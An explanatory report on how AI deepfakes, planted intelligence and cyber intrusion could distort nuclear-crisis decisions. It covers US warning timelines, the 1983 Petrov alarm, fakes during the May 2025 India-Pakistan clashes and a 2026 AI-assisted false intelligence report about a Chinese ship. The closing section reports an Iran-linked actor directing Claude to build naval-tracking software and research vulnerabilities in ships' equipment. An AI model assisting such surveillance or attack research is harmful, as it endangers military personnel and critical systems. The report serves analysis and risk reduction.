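# AI-enabled disinformation, deepfakes and cyber threats to communication in nuclear crises

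## How nuclear-armed states detect attack, decide and talk to each other

In a nuclear crisis, leaders of nuclear-armed states have to judge what an adversary is doing and intends, sometimes within minutes, using information that other people and machines gather, process and pass on. Artificial intelligence has made convincing false text, voices and video cheap to produce, and cyber operations can disable or falsify the channels that carry warnings and messages. Officials, military officers and research institutes have therefore begun to ask how false information could lead a leader to order a nuclear strike, or to take a lesser step that provokes one.

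In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that this consensus overshadows a harder problem, which is that leaders may keep full control of the decision but place false confidence in the information behind it. Deepfakes, planted reports and hacked networks are part of this problem because they affect the information that reaches human decision-makers. They would matter even if no machine could launch a weapon.

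Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is false content that people spread without that intent, so a clip can start as disinformation and become misinformation when people who believe it forward it. Synthetic media is any text, audio, image or video that AI generates, whether or not it is deceptive. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video that AI has made or altered so that it falsely depicts a real person or event. Much disinformation involves no AI, such as an old photograph of a missile convoy shared with a new date.

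### From first detection to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. American NC3 includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Many of these systems also serve conventional forces.

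A missile launched from a silo on the other side of the world would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine closer to the coast would take about 15. American infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Early-warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary assessment of whether North America is under attack (Blair 2018, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*).

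The crews do not want to base that assessment on satellites alone. Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a missile warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. The United States uses infrared satellites and ground-based radar. A trick of the light that misleads an infrared sensor should not affect a radar, but radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into view. The five main American warning radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might decide before the radars could provide any data. The two kinds of sensor can also confirm that a missile is in flight without showing whether its warhead is nuclear or why it was fired.

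While the data come in, officers bring more and more senior people into a series of conference calls. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, distinguishes early sessions that assess the warning, a missile attack conference once the indications are stronger, and a final one that oversees the transmission of orders. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join immediately. Otherwise it depends on how confident the crews are, what other intelligence shows, and especially whether the United States is already in a crisis with the country concerned. An ambiguous reading that a crew would dismiss on a quiet day looks more threatening after a week of alarming news, so a deceiver can influence how crews interpret sensor data without tampering with the sensors.

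Blair wrote that even the worst false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president, but that the president had since been notified of ambiguous threats several times because missile testing had grown in Asia and Iran. In some exercises and real incidents, none of the key advisers joined the call in time, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

The president would then have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, according to the usual estimate, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. Blair put it at six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last 30 seconds. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an analysis for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish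 that an attack is under way and to get American missiles out of their silos. The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about those earlier and later steps, and no real attack has tested any of these assumptions.

All three figures describe the most hurried case, in which the president wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. The president may also wait, and US submarines at sea could still retaliate later. Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only after absorbing the whole attack. In slower crises, Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. Any assessment of a deepfake therefore has to start with how much time leaders have. If experts need three hours to expose a forged video, their finding would come too late for a president who has six minutes to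 decide, but in time for a cabinet that meets again the next day.

After deciding to launch, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to prove his or her identity. The Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute, and launch crews compare its codes with those in their own safes. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order, submarine-launched missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall either. The procedure is a strict form of authentication, meaning proof that a message comes from its stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way, but it does not protect against a genuine order from a president who believes something false. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, divides a nuclear decision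 into assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the forces. False information distorts the assessment, and the other two phases can then work as intended.

### Other nuclear-armed states

The United States has published far more about this sequence than any other nuclear power, but its timings are a poor guide to other countries. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe the main differences in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Russia, like the United States, runs a vast system from the Cold War that links hundreds of sites and platforms under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware to replace, so China can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan place the decision under collective bodies headed by the prime minister, the Political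 Council in India and the National Command Authority in Pakistan. The Pakistani body has a military staff, the Strategic Plans Division, that manages nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command centres close to the seat of government, and Saltini and colleagues see a risk that one failure could disable the whole system.

Missiles fired between neighbouring states arrive within minutes, which leaves even less time to check a warning than an American president would have. Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all communication ends. Outsiders can say very little with confidence about North Korea or about Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal.

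### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person distrusting a machine's report occurred in the Soviet Union in September 1983, when relations with Washington were very bad. Soviet aircraft had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. In the early hours of the 26th, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow when a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Four more launch alerts followed, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer readouts and inform the leadership. Instead, he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, as he later told the BBC's Russian Service (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

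Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert on his screen. He had been briefed that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made no sense as an opening attack, as Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* and other accounts report. He also knew that the satellite system was unreliable. Operators who were separately watching the American missile fields told him that they saw nothing, although the rules treated them as a support service. Even the strength of the alert, which had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, made him suspicious. But he had no confirmation from a different kind of physical sensor when he needed it, because ground-based radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains. He was never certain, and thirty years later he put the odds at fifty-fifty.

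Several levels of command stood above Petrov, and any of them might have recognised the error, so popular accounts overstate his role when they make him the only barrier to nuclear war. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the likely danger was that passing the alert on as real might have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the system to carry a launch order from the leadership. Petrov overruled the computer because of what he already believed about how Americans would attack, and disinformation could change such beliefs. An officer who had spent that week reading convincing reports of a small American strike aimed at the Kremlin might have found five missiles plausible.

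### Deception, error and failure

Petrov faced a technical failure, in which equipment produces a false result without anyone making a mistake at the controls or trying to mislead. In an honest error, a person misreads something, presses the wrong key or passes on a false report in good faith. Deliberate deception requires someone who wants the leader to believe a falsehood. Writers on nuclear risk often group all three under "false alarm" or "misinformation". They are hard to tell apart even decades later, so a duty officer with three minutes may well fail to do so. For example, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, recalled a night-time call telling him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Blair blames a defective computer chip, while the Arms Control Association attributes the alarm to attack-simulation software that had somehow entered the live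 warning system.

The cause of a false warning matters because an accident and a cyberattack call for different responses. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The military had detected no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Knight-Boyle asks what would have happened during a real confrontation, when officials might have wondered whether an adversary had broken into the warning system. A president who mistook the error for a cyberattack, and possibly the start of a war, might put nuclear forces on higher alert. The adversary, having done nothing, would see no innocent explanation for the American preparations and would raise its own readiness. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a crisis grows more violent because states take steps without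 intending or foreseeing their effect on the other side. The right response to the error would have been to correct it quickly and tell the adversary about it.

The opposite mistake, dismissing a real intrusion as a glitch, is also dangerous because the leader will go on trusting a channel that the adversary controls. Convincing forgeries that are easy to make increase the risk of both mistakes, since leaders can plausibly suspect deception behind any odd report and an adversary can plausibly pass off real deception as a glitch.

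### Where a leader's beliefs come from

A leader in a crisis learns about the adversary from three sources, and false information can enter through each. Public information, which includes news, social media, commercial satellite images and politicians' statements, is the most exposed. Leaders, their advisers and their voters all see it, and it isn't subject to any rule as strict as dual phenomenology, which requires two different types of sensor to confirm an attack.

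Information also comes from the state's own systems, from warning satellites to intelligence reports, some of which analysts may now draft with AI. People still make the final judgment about this information. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American warning systems are semi-automated and that human operators interpret their output. However, the Pentagon has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

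Finally, states receive messages from the adversary itself. Moscow and Washington have had a hotline, a direct link for crises, since 1963. During the Cold War they also agreed to give notice of missile tests so that warning crews could recognize them. Some contacts are far less formal. In 2020 and early 2021, when President Donald Trump's conduct was causing alarm, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack. Such a call can calm a crisis only if the recipient believes that the voice is real and the speaker is sincere.

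## Deepfakes and false reports in public view

Concern about false public information in a nuclear crisis predates today's generative AI. In October 2017 the Stanley Foundation, a US policy organisation now called the Stanley Center, held a roundtable on social media and nuclear decisions. The resulting brief, *Three Tweets to Midnight*, warned that false information could shape a leader's outlook over the days, weeks or years before a crisis. It considered this the likelier danger, and thought a leader was unlikely to wake up one morning and decide to launch. A leader who may have four minutes or less to decide will rely on beliefs formed earlier. The brief acknowledged that it was unclear under which conditions, if any, such influence was possible.

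A book with the same title followed in 2020. Its opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020), describes how the Cuban missile crisis might have unfolded with modern media. Private analysts publish satellite pictures of the Soviet missiles before Kennedy is ready to speak, disgruntled officials leak the invasion plan, and he loses the days he actually had to deliberate in private. The chapter uses Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Social media platforms encourage fast thinking in their users, as does a deadline of a few minutes.

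In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Hersman (2020) questioned the image of escalation as a ladder that states climb rung by rung. "Wormhole escalation" is Hersman's term for a crisis that jumps from propaganda and hacking to the nuclear level. The jump can start with a "fake-out", in which a forgery is so compelling that leaders act before anyone exposes it. It can also start when political pressure pushes leaders to act on a story they know is partly false.

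Lin, a co-author of the 2020 chapter, has since added generative AI to the argument. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Lin (2026) writes that language models let people with little expertise produce enormous volumes of text, and increasingly images and video, so more people can attempt deception. The article presents three hypothetical scenarios, which a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) newsletter lists as Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. Drollette (2026) writes in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* that AI contributes to escalation in these scenarios by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and disturbing the signals that nuclear states send each other. Such scenarios can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not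 how probable it is.

A US Special Operations leader voiced a similar fear in August 2026, warning that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

For a public fake to make a nuclear crisis worse, four things have to be true:

1. The fake convinces those who see it.
2. It reaches the leader, or a public the leader answers to, before anyone corrects it.
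3. It changes the leader's view of the adversary's intentions, or it raises the political cost of restraint.
4. That change favours escalation over delay.

### Does the fake convince?

Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any party to a conflict could now generate realistic audio, video and text of its opponent's leaders. Dumbacher (2025) gives two examples in the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*. A few weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023, another led people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation.

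However, wide circulation is weak evidence that people believed a fake, and Ukraine kept fighting. People tend to accept claims that fit what they already think, and Jablanski and colleagues acknowledge that propaganda may strengthen existing opinions without changing anyone's mind. A forged threat would therefore probably have little effect on a leader who trusts the adversary. Leaders who already expect an attack are easier to deceive, and more leaders expect one during a nuclear crisis than at other times.

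### Does it arrive before the correction?

Publicly circulating fakes can reach an American president in at least two ways. When the warning system detects a possible attack, officials try to verify it with classified and unclassified sources, and Dumbacher notes that they might check social media and foreign news for context and eyewitness accounts. President Trump also sees deepfakes directly on his own phone and sometimes reposts them, as do many of his close advisers.

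Corrections usually spread more slowly than the falsehoods they correct. Hersman cites a 2018 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of rumours on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, which found that falsehoods were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than the truth. In April 2018, a self-described cardiologist claimed that a photograph of two child victims of a Syrian gas attack was staged. The claim gathered 12,569 retweets in less than a week, while the same user's correction, posted two days after the claim, gathered 43. These figures describe ordinary users, so they don't show whether a head of government, with staff whose job is to filter information, would see the false version first or see it alone.

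Timing also limits what a fake can do. In the few minutes after a missile warning, a new video could hardly reach officials on a secure conference call. A crisis that lasts for weeks gives a forgery more time to spread but also gives analysts time to expose it. Social media can help analysts as well as spread fakes. One participant in the 2017 roundtable had used live social media reports to estimate the range of a North Korean missile before its flight ended. Fakes probably have the best chance in a crisis that lasts for hours or a few days, because a forgery can spread widely in that time and a trusted correction may come too late.

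### Does it change the leader's judgement?

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that leaders have secret intelligence. The Stanley Foundation brief acknowledges that national intelligence services see more, and with greater confidence, than anyone who works from public material. A video also does not register on satellites or radar, so on its own it cannot satisfy dual phenomenology or produce a confirmed warning of missile attack.

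But sensors detect objects, and leaders also have to judge intentions. In Dumbacher's examples, an American leader who has watched a deepfake mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on US allies. In both cases the sensors correctly detect real missiles, but the deepfake misleads the leader about why they were fired. Dumbacher adds that policymakers may be more inclined to believe their own eyes and devices than an intelligence assessment. That would weaken the protection that classified sources offer, though this depends heavily on the leader.

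A fake may also affect a crisis by influencing the public. In her chapter in the 2020 book, as Jablanski and colleagues summarise it, Kelly Greenhill argues that rumours and conspiracy theories can create resolve that did not exist before, and that leaders find it hard to retreat from aggressive words they have broadcast.

Evidence that false stories sway whole populations in this way is weak. Jablanski and colleagues say that findings in psychology suggest, but do not conclusively show, that social media affects public opinion. They add that social media may only reveal opinions people already held.

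*AI nuclear integration* describes an experiment in which participants assessed five hypothetical nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. Some participants also saw an "AI-generated" risk assessment that the experimenter had manipulated. The experiment tested trust in a machine's advice, so it is more relevant to intelligence systems than to fakes in public view.

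### Does it favour escalation over delay?

Psychology gives some reason to expect escalation. Stress narrows attention and makes people less receptive to information that contradicts their beliefs. People who think they are losing also tend to accept greater risks. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

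The evidence comes from a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. One group learned that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6 per cent supported it. Another group learned that it would kill 2 million, and 27.6 per cent still supported it. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent. But overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller strike, which looked moderate by comparison.

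The participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the outcome, so the percentages do not apply to a president or a general. They also had accurate casualty figures. Slovic and Lin conclude that better information would not by itself lead to better decisions. This complicates the argument about deepfakes, because the same misjudgements can occur without a fake. The experiment makes it more believable that a frightened leader would choose badly, but it does not show how much a forgery would add to that risk.

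False information can also slow a decision down. After the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018, the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik put out 138 contradictory accounts in four weeks, according to a King's College London study that Hersman cites. The accounts were meant to create doubt, and some European governments were indeed reluctant to punish Moscow. A leader who no longer knows what to believe may wait. In a nuclear crisis that would often be the safer mistake, and it is less dangerous for a country whose submarines can still retaliate after an attack than for one with a small and vulnerable arsenal. Lin instead expects floods of plausible false leads to overload analysts and shorten the time for decisions. Either could happen, probably depending on whether the leader fears losing the weapons by waiting.

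### A fabricated story and a nuclear warning, December 2016

In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, apparently believed a false news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons over its supposed role in Syria. He replied on Twitter: "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." The Stanley Foundation brief cites the episode as an example of how online falsehoods can inflame a conflict.

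The story was plain text and needed no AI. It reached a minister before a correction did and changed what he believed about another state's intentions. His response was more hostile than silence would have been. However, Pakistan and Israel were not in a military confrontation, he faced no deadline, and a tweet is far less serious than an order to nuclear forces. The episode shows that a minister with access to government intelligence can still respond to a news story before checking it.

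A case in the Persian Gulf had more serious consequences, though it did not involve nuclear weapons. In May 2017 hackers reportedly planted inflammatory statements by Qatar's emir on the Qatar News Agency. Qatari officials denied them, but neighbouring states still cut diplomatic ties and closed air and land routes. Their decision to act despite the denial suggests that the forgery may have been a pretext for measures they already wanted to take. A government can use a fake without being deceived by it. Russia's 2022 claim that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb" raises the same suspicion.

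### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is a much harder test, because two nuclear-armed states were exchanging fire while synthetic media circulated in both. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of involvement, which Pakistan denied, and on 7 May India launched strikes called Operation Sindoor. The clashes lasted until 10 May. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, later six, and denied losing any of its own, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

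Aircraft losses were therefore a sensitive subject when Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, held a news conference on 8 May. Indian accounts soon circulated a video in which he appeared to admit losing two JF-17 fighters. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) reported that the video appeared to splice real footage with fabricated content. In India, Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025) found on 9 May that the voice was AI-generated and did not match the lip movements. Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed the finding. Pakistan's Soch Fact Check, which had received the clip through WhatsApp, ran the audio through a detection tool, which also flagged it as fake.

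Fact-checkers on both sides of the border rejected the video, the first of them within about a day. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* reports that some outlets had already run the supposed admission as news, which they then removed.

Much of the other false material needed no advanced technology. EBU Spotlight's *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'* traced supposed scenes of the fighting to other wars and video games. The news report *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* describes game imagery passed off as the downing of a Pakistani jet, footage from Ukraine as air strikes on Pakistan, a false claim that Karachi port had been captured, and doctored images behind reports that the former prime minister Imran Khan had been murdered. Many of the posts first came from Indian accounts and gained millions of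 views, and some of India's most-watched television news repeated the misinformation.

Pakistani accounts also spread false reports, including of a drone strike on a military post in Jalandhar and attacks on civilians at the Ambala airbase, according to Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025). The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian channel that shared the Chaudhry video, had urged its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". A better forgery would make little difference to followers who take this advice, because they share news without caring whether it is true.

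The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* calls the dangers of AI in nuclear crises "operational" in South Asia and only theoretical in Washington and Beijing. The evidence from May 2025 partly supports that claim, because fakes convinced people and reached mass audiences before corrections did. It has not been established whether either government made a military or political decision because of a fake, and television coverage does not show what ministers and generals believed.

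It is also unclear whether the fakes made the crisis easier or harder to end. Most of those aimed at Indian viewers showed India winning. After the 2019 air battle between India and Pakistan, India insisted that it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, while US officials who counted Pakistan's F-16s reportedly found none missing. Hersman suggests that such conflicting claims of victory may let both governments stop fighting without admitting defeat, but regards the resulting calm as temporary. False victories in 2025 could have helped in the same way. They could equally have made a ceasefire harder to accept, since viewers who believe that their forces hold Karachi port will wonder why those forces should stop. A forged announcement of an imminent nuclear strike would be far more dangerous than a forged admission of losses, and the events of May 2025 offer little guidance on how leaders would react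 to such an announcement.

### When real evidence looks fake

More false admissions followed the fighting. In July 2025 a manipulated video appeared to show India's Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, conceding the loss of seven jets. Chowdhury (2025), in *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan Admitting 7 Jet Losses To Pakistan*, placed it within a wider pattern of fakes about Indian officers. Dawn examined another fake in which the Indian army chief appears to admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers. Once such clips are common, viewers can mistake a genuine admission for a fake.

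The liar's dividend is the advantage a deceiver gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. During the 2024 US election campaign, Donald Trump accused his opponents of posting AI-generated pictures of large rally crowds, an accusation that The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* calls baseless. In a nuclear crisis, the disputed evidence might be footage of a missile convoy or of an accident at a weapons base. People could also dismiss a leader's real offer to stand down as fake, which would do more harm than a successful forgery of a minor event.

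Governments with their own satellites depend less on public video, so the dividend probably matters most for the public, journalists and states with weak intelligence services. The dividend may occasionally help to calm a crisis, because a government that does not want to retaliate for a provocative recording can call it a probable fake.

### Labels and joint checks

Dumbacher wants technical experts to keep working on ways to label fraudulent content and slow its spread, but doubts that anyone can police open sources well enough for leaders to rely on them. The May 2025 material supports this doubt. A clip forwarded through WhatsApp can easily lose a label that a public platform attached to it. Old footage from Gaza is authentic video with a false caption, so a marker for AI-generated content would not apply to it. Viewers may also mistake an unlabelled video for a genuine one. Labels can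 still reduce the number of people who pass on a fake by mistake, which is useful when public anger limits a leader's choices.

Rules for decision-makers look more promising than marks on the content. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, favours institutional safeguards over digital ones. Dumbacher suggests US law could require a president to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or to set aside time for intelligence professionals to check the information behind the decision. Such rules would work even against a forgery that detectors had missed, provided the president followed them.

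India and Pakistan could also create a joint mechanism for checking suspected fakes. This looks technically feasible, because fact-checkers in both countries reached the same verdict on the Chaudhry video independently, without official help. A joint verdict would be more credible than a government's own denial, since Pakistan would deny losing two jets whether or not it had lost them. The politics are harder. During the fighting, each government would have to help refute stories that flatter its own forces, and neither would reveal secret intelligence to settle a dispute about what happened on the battlefield. A narrower arrangement might survive these pressures. Specialists from both sides would rule only on whether a named official had said certain words, using original recordings supplied by the two militaries. This would have covered the video of General Chaudhry but not the claim about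 Karachi port.

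## False information inside intelligence, warning and command systems

The intelligence a government uses to check a suspicious video may also be false. An AI tool can make errors, such as misreading a document or inventing a fact. An adversary can plant false material where analysts or their software will collect it. An intruder can enter the system and alter or block the data. Security staff looking for a break-in would find nothing in the first two cases, because a tool's error involves no adversary and planted material arrives through normal collection.

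### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report to the US military wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026) summarises their sources' accounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

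An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as weapon components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and halted the operation.

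This was an error, and nobody has suggested that China or anyone else deceived the analyst. The account comes from four unnamed people. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One of the four said the episode "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have meant a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state, but many further decisions would have had to go wrong before it became a war. The summaries differ about who erred. Schuler blames the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst. Both can be right, since the analyst passed on what the chatbot had produced.

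Planted material, such as a forged manifest, could enter at the same point, and the second use of AI would make it look just as official. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers who receive such a product tend to assume that colleagues have already weighed the evidence.

A forgery would also have been harder to catch. The officials found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence, which presumably did not support the report. A forged manifest would have supported the report, so they would have had to doubt the manifest itself to find the error.

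### When two reports are really one

Analysts guard against a bad source by looking for a second, but this works only if the second source is independent of the first.

Suppose a government's analysts put the odds that an adversary is preparing a nuclear strike at 1 to 1,000. They then receive a report of a kind that is 20 times as likely to appear if the preparations are real as if they are not. The report multiplies the odds by 20, to 20 to 1,000, which is a probability of about 2 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies them by 20 again:

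1/1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400/1,000, or a probability of 400/1,400, about 29 per cent.

If the second report repeats the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 2 per cent. Analysts who mistake the copy for independent confirmation will overestimate the probability roughly fifteenfold. The absolute error grows in a crisis, when an attack already seems more likely. With starting odds of 1 to 100, two independent reports give a probability of 80 per cent, while one report and its copy give 17 per cent. A leader might treat 80 per cent as near certainty but keep checking at 17 per cent.

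A deliberately planted report is worse than a copied one. If a third country wants the two rivals to fight and would plant the report whether or not a strike was coming, the report is not evidence of a strike. It should leave the odds unchanged instead of multiplying them by 20, so the probability stays at about 0.1 per cent.

Analysts often find it hard to see when several reports repeat the same source. A planted document might turn up in a news article, in an intercepted conversation between officials who have read the article, and in a chatbot's answer that draws on both. Intelligence services hide the identity of their sources even from many of their own analysts, who may then count the one document as three separate sources. AI summaries can make this worse, because rewriting removes the shared phrases and repeated mistakes that would reveal a common origin.

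### Intrusion into warning and command systems

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, convened former officials, military leaders and technical experts in 2016 to examine cyber threats to American nuclear weapons. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, describe the four scenarios that the group considered:

- During a crisis with Russia, warning screens show many incoming missiles, and the president has minutes to decide whether the attack is real.
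- A cyberattack cuts communications between leaders, between operators and nuclear forces, or between rival governments.
- An adversary slips a flaw or malicious code into a nuclear weapon through its suppliers, so that leaders can no longer be confident it will work.
- The security systems fail at a European base that stores American nuclear weapons, and weeks later at least one weapon turns out to be missing.

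Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a deliberately faked warning plausible because accidents have already produced similar false alarms, including the Soviet one of 1983. Those accidents show that warning crews can receive convincing false data, but not that an outsider could produce it on purpose. Their report also suggests that a non-state group or a third party would be the most plausible culprit. A state that faked an attack by its own missiles would invite retaliation, so it would have more reason to blind the warning system to hide a real attack.

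In the supplier scenario, a false but credible claim to have planted malicious code could have the same effect as the code itself, according to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer. An adversary could therefore damage a government's trust in its weapons with disinformation alone, and engineers might need a long time to prove that no code had been planted.

How easily an intruder could falsify a warning depends on the design of a state's network. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that attacks on individual sensors would achieve little against a modern network, because it has many different sensors and its software can discard readings that disagree with the rest. The centres that process the data are more exposed. Data altered there could affect the system's overall assessment, and operators who found even a small manipulation might stop trusting any of its output.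 Schneider considers such attacks on data more likely, and more dangerous, than attempts to destroy equipment. The command centres that control the weapons would be the most valuable targets but the hardest to reach.

### A wargame with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) had earlier used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to test how people react to cyber threats against NC3. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

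The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had cyber access that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons temporarily. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had the same access to their own NC3. The third group had both the access and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
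|---|---|---|
| Access only | 41% | 21% |
| Access and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The game gave little support to many scholars' expectation that vulnerable states would strike first for fear of losing the ability to strike at all. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with access to the neighbour's NC3 used them in the second. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it led to greater nuclear restraint.

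Cyber access made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with access alone used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Many combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear weapons by conventional means. A little over 30 per cent of teams without access still included its use in their plans. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber tools is a greater danger than fear of the other side's.

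Some teams responded to vulnerability in their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by giving lower commanders authority to launch, or by automating retaliation. One team ordered commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had been used. A false claim to have penetrated a country's NC3 might push its leaders towards similar measures, although the game did not test this.

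Nuclear weapons appeared in only 9 per cent of the second-scenario games, about ten teams at most, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent reflects only a few decisions. Only 16 per cent of players reported nuclear expertise, and no live opponent answered their moves. The researchers deliberately assumed a worst-case cyber tool that would be unlikely to exist unless a state had built a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups. Most importantly, the game concerned the loss of the ability to launch. Players never had to decide whether a warning was false, so their restraint does not show how leaders would react to altered data. Shanahan argues more broadly that no current simulation can capture the whole of NC3 in a real crisis, which makes exercises crucial but insufficient.

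### What AI adds to cyber operations

In September 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models, announced that it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran. According to Schuler's summary, the actor used Claude to help build software that tracked US naval positions using public information. The resulting material included identifiers for ships and aircraft and information about military personnel. The actor also directed Claude to research vulnerabilities in ships' satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial control systems.

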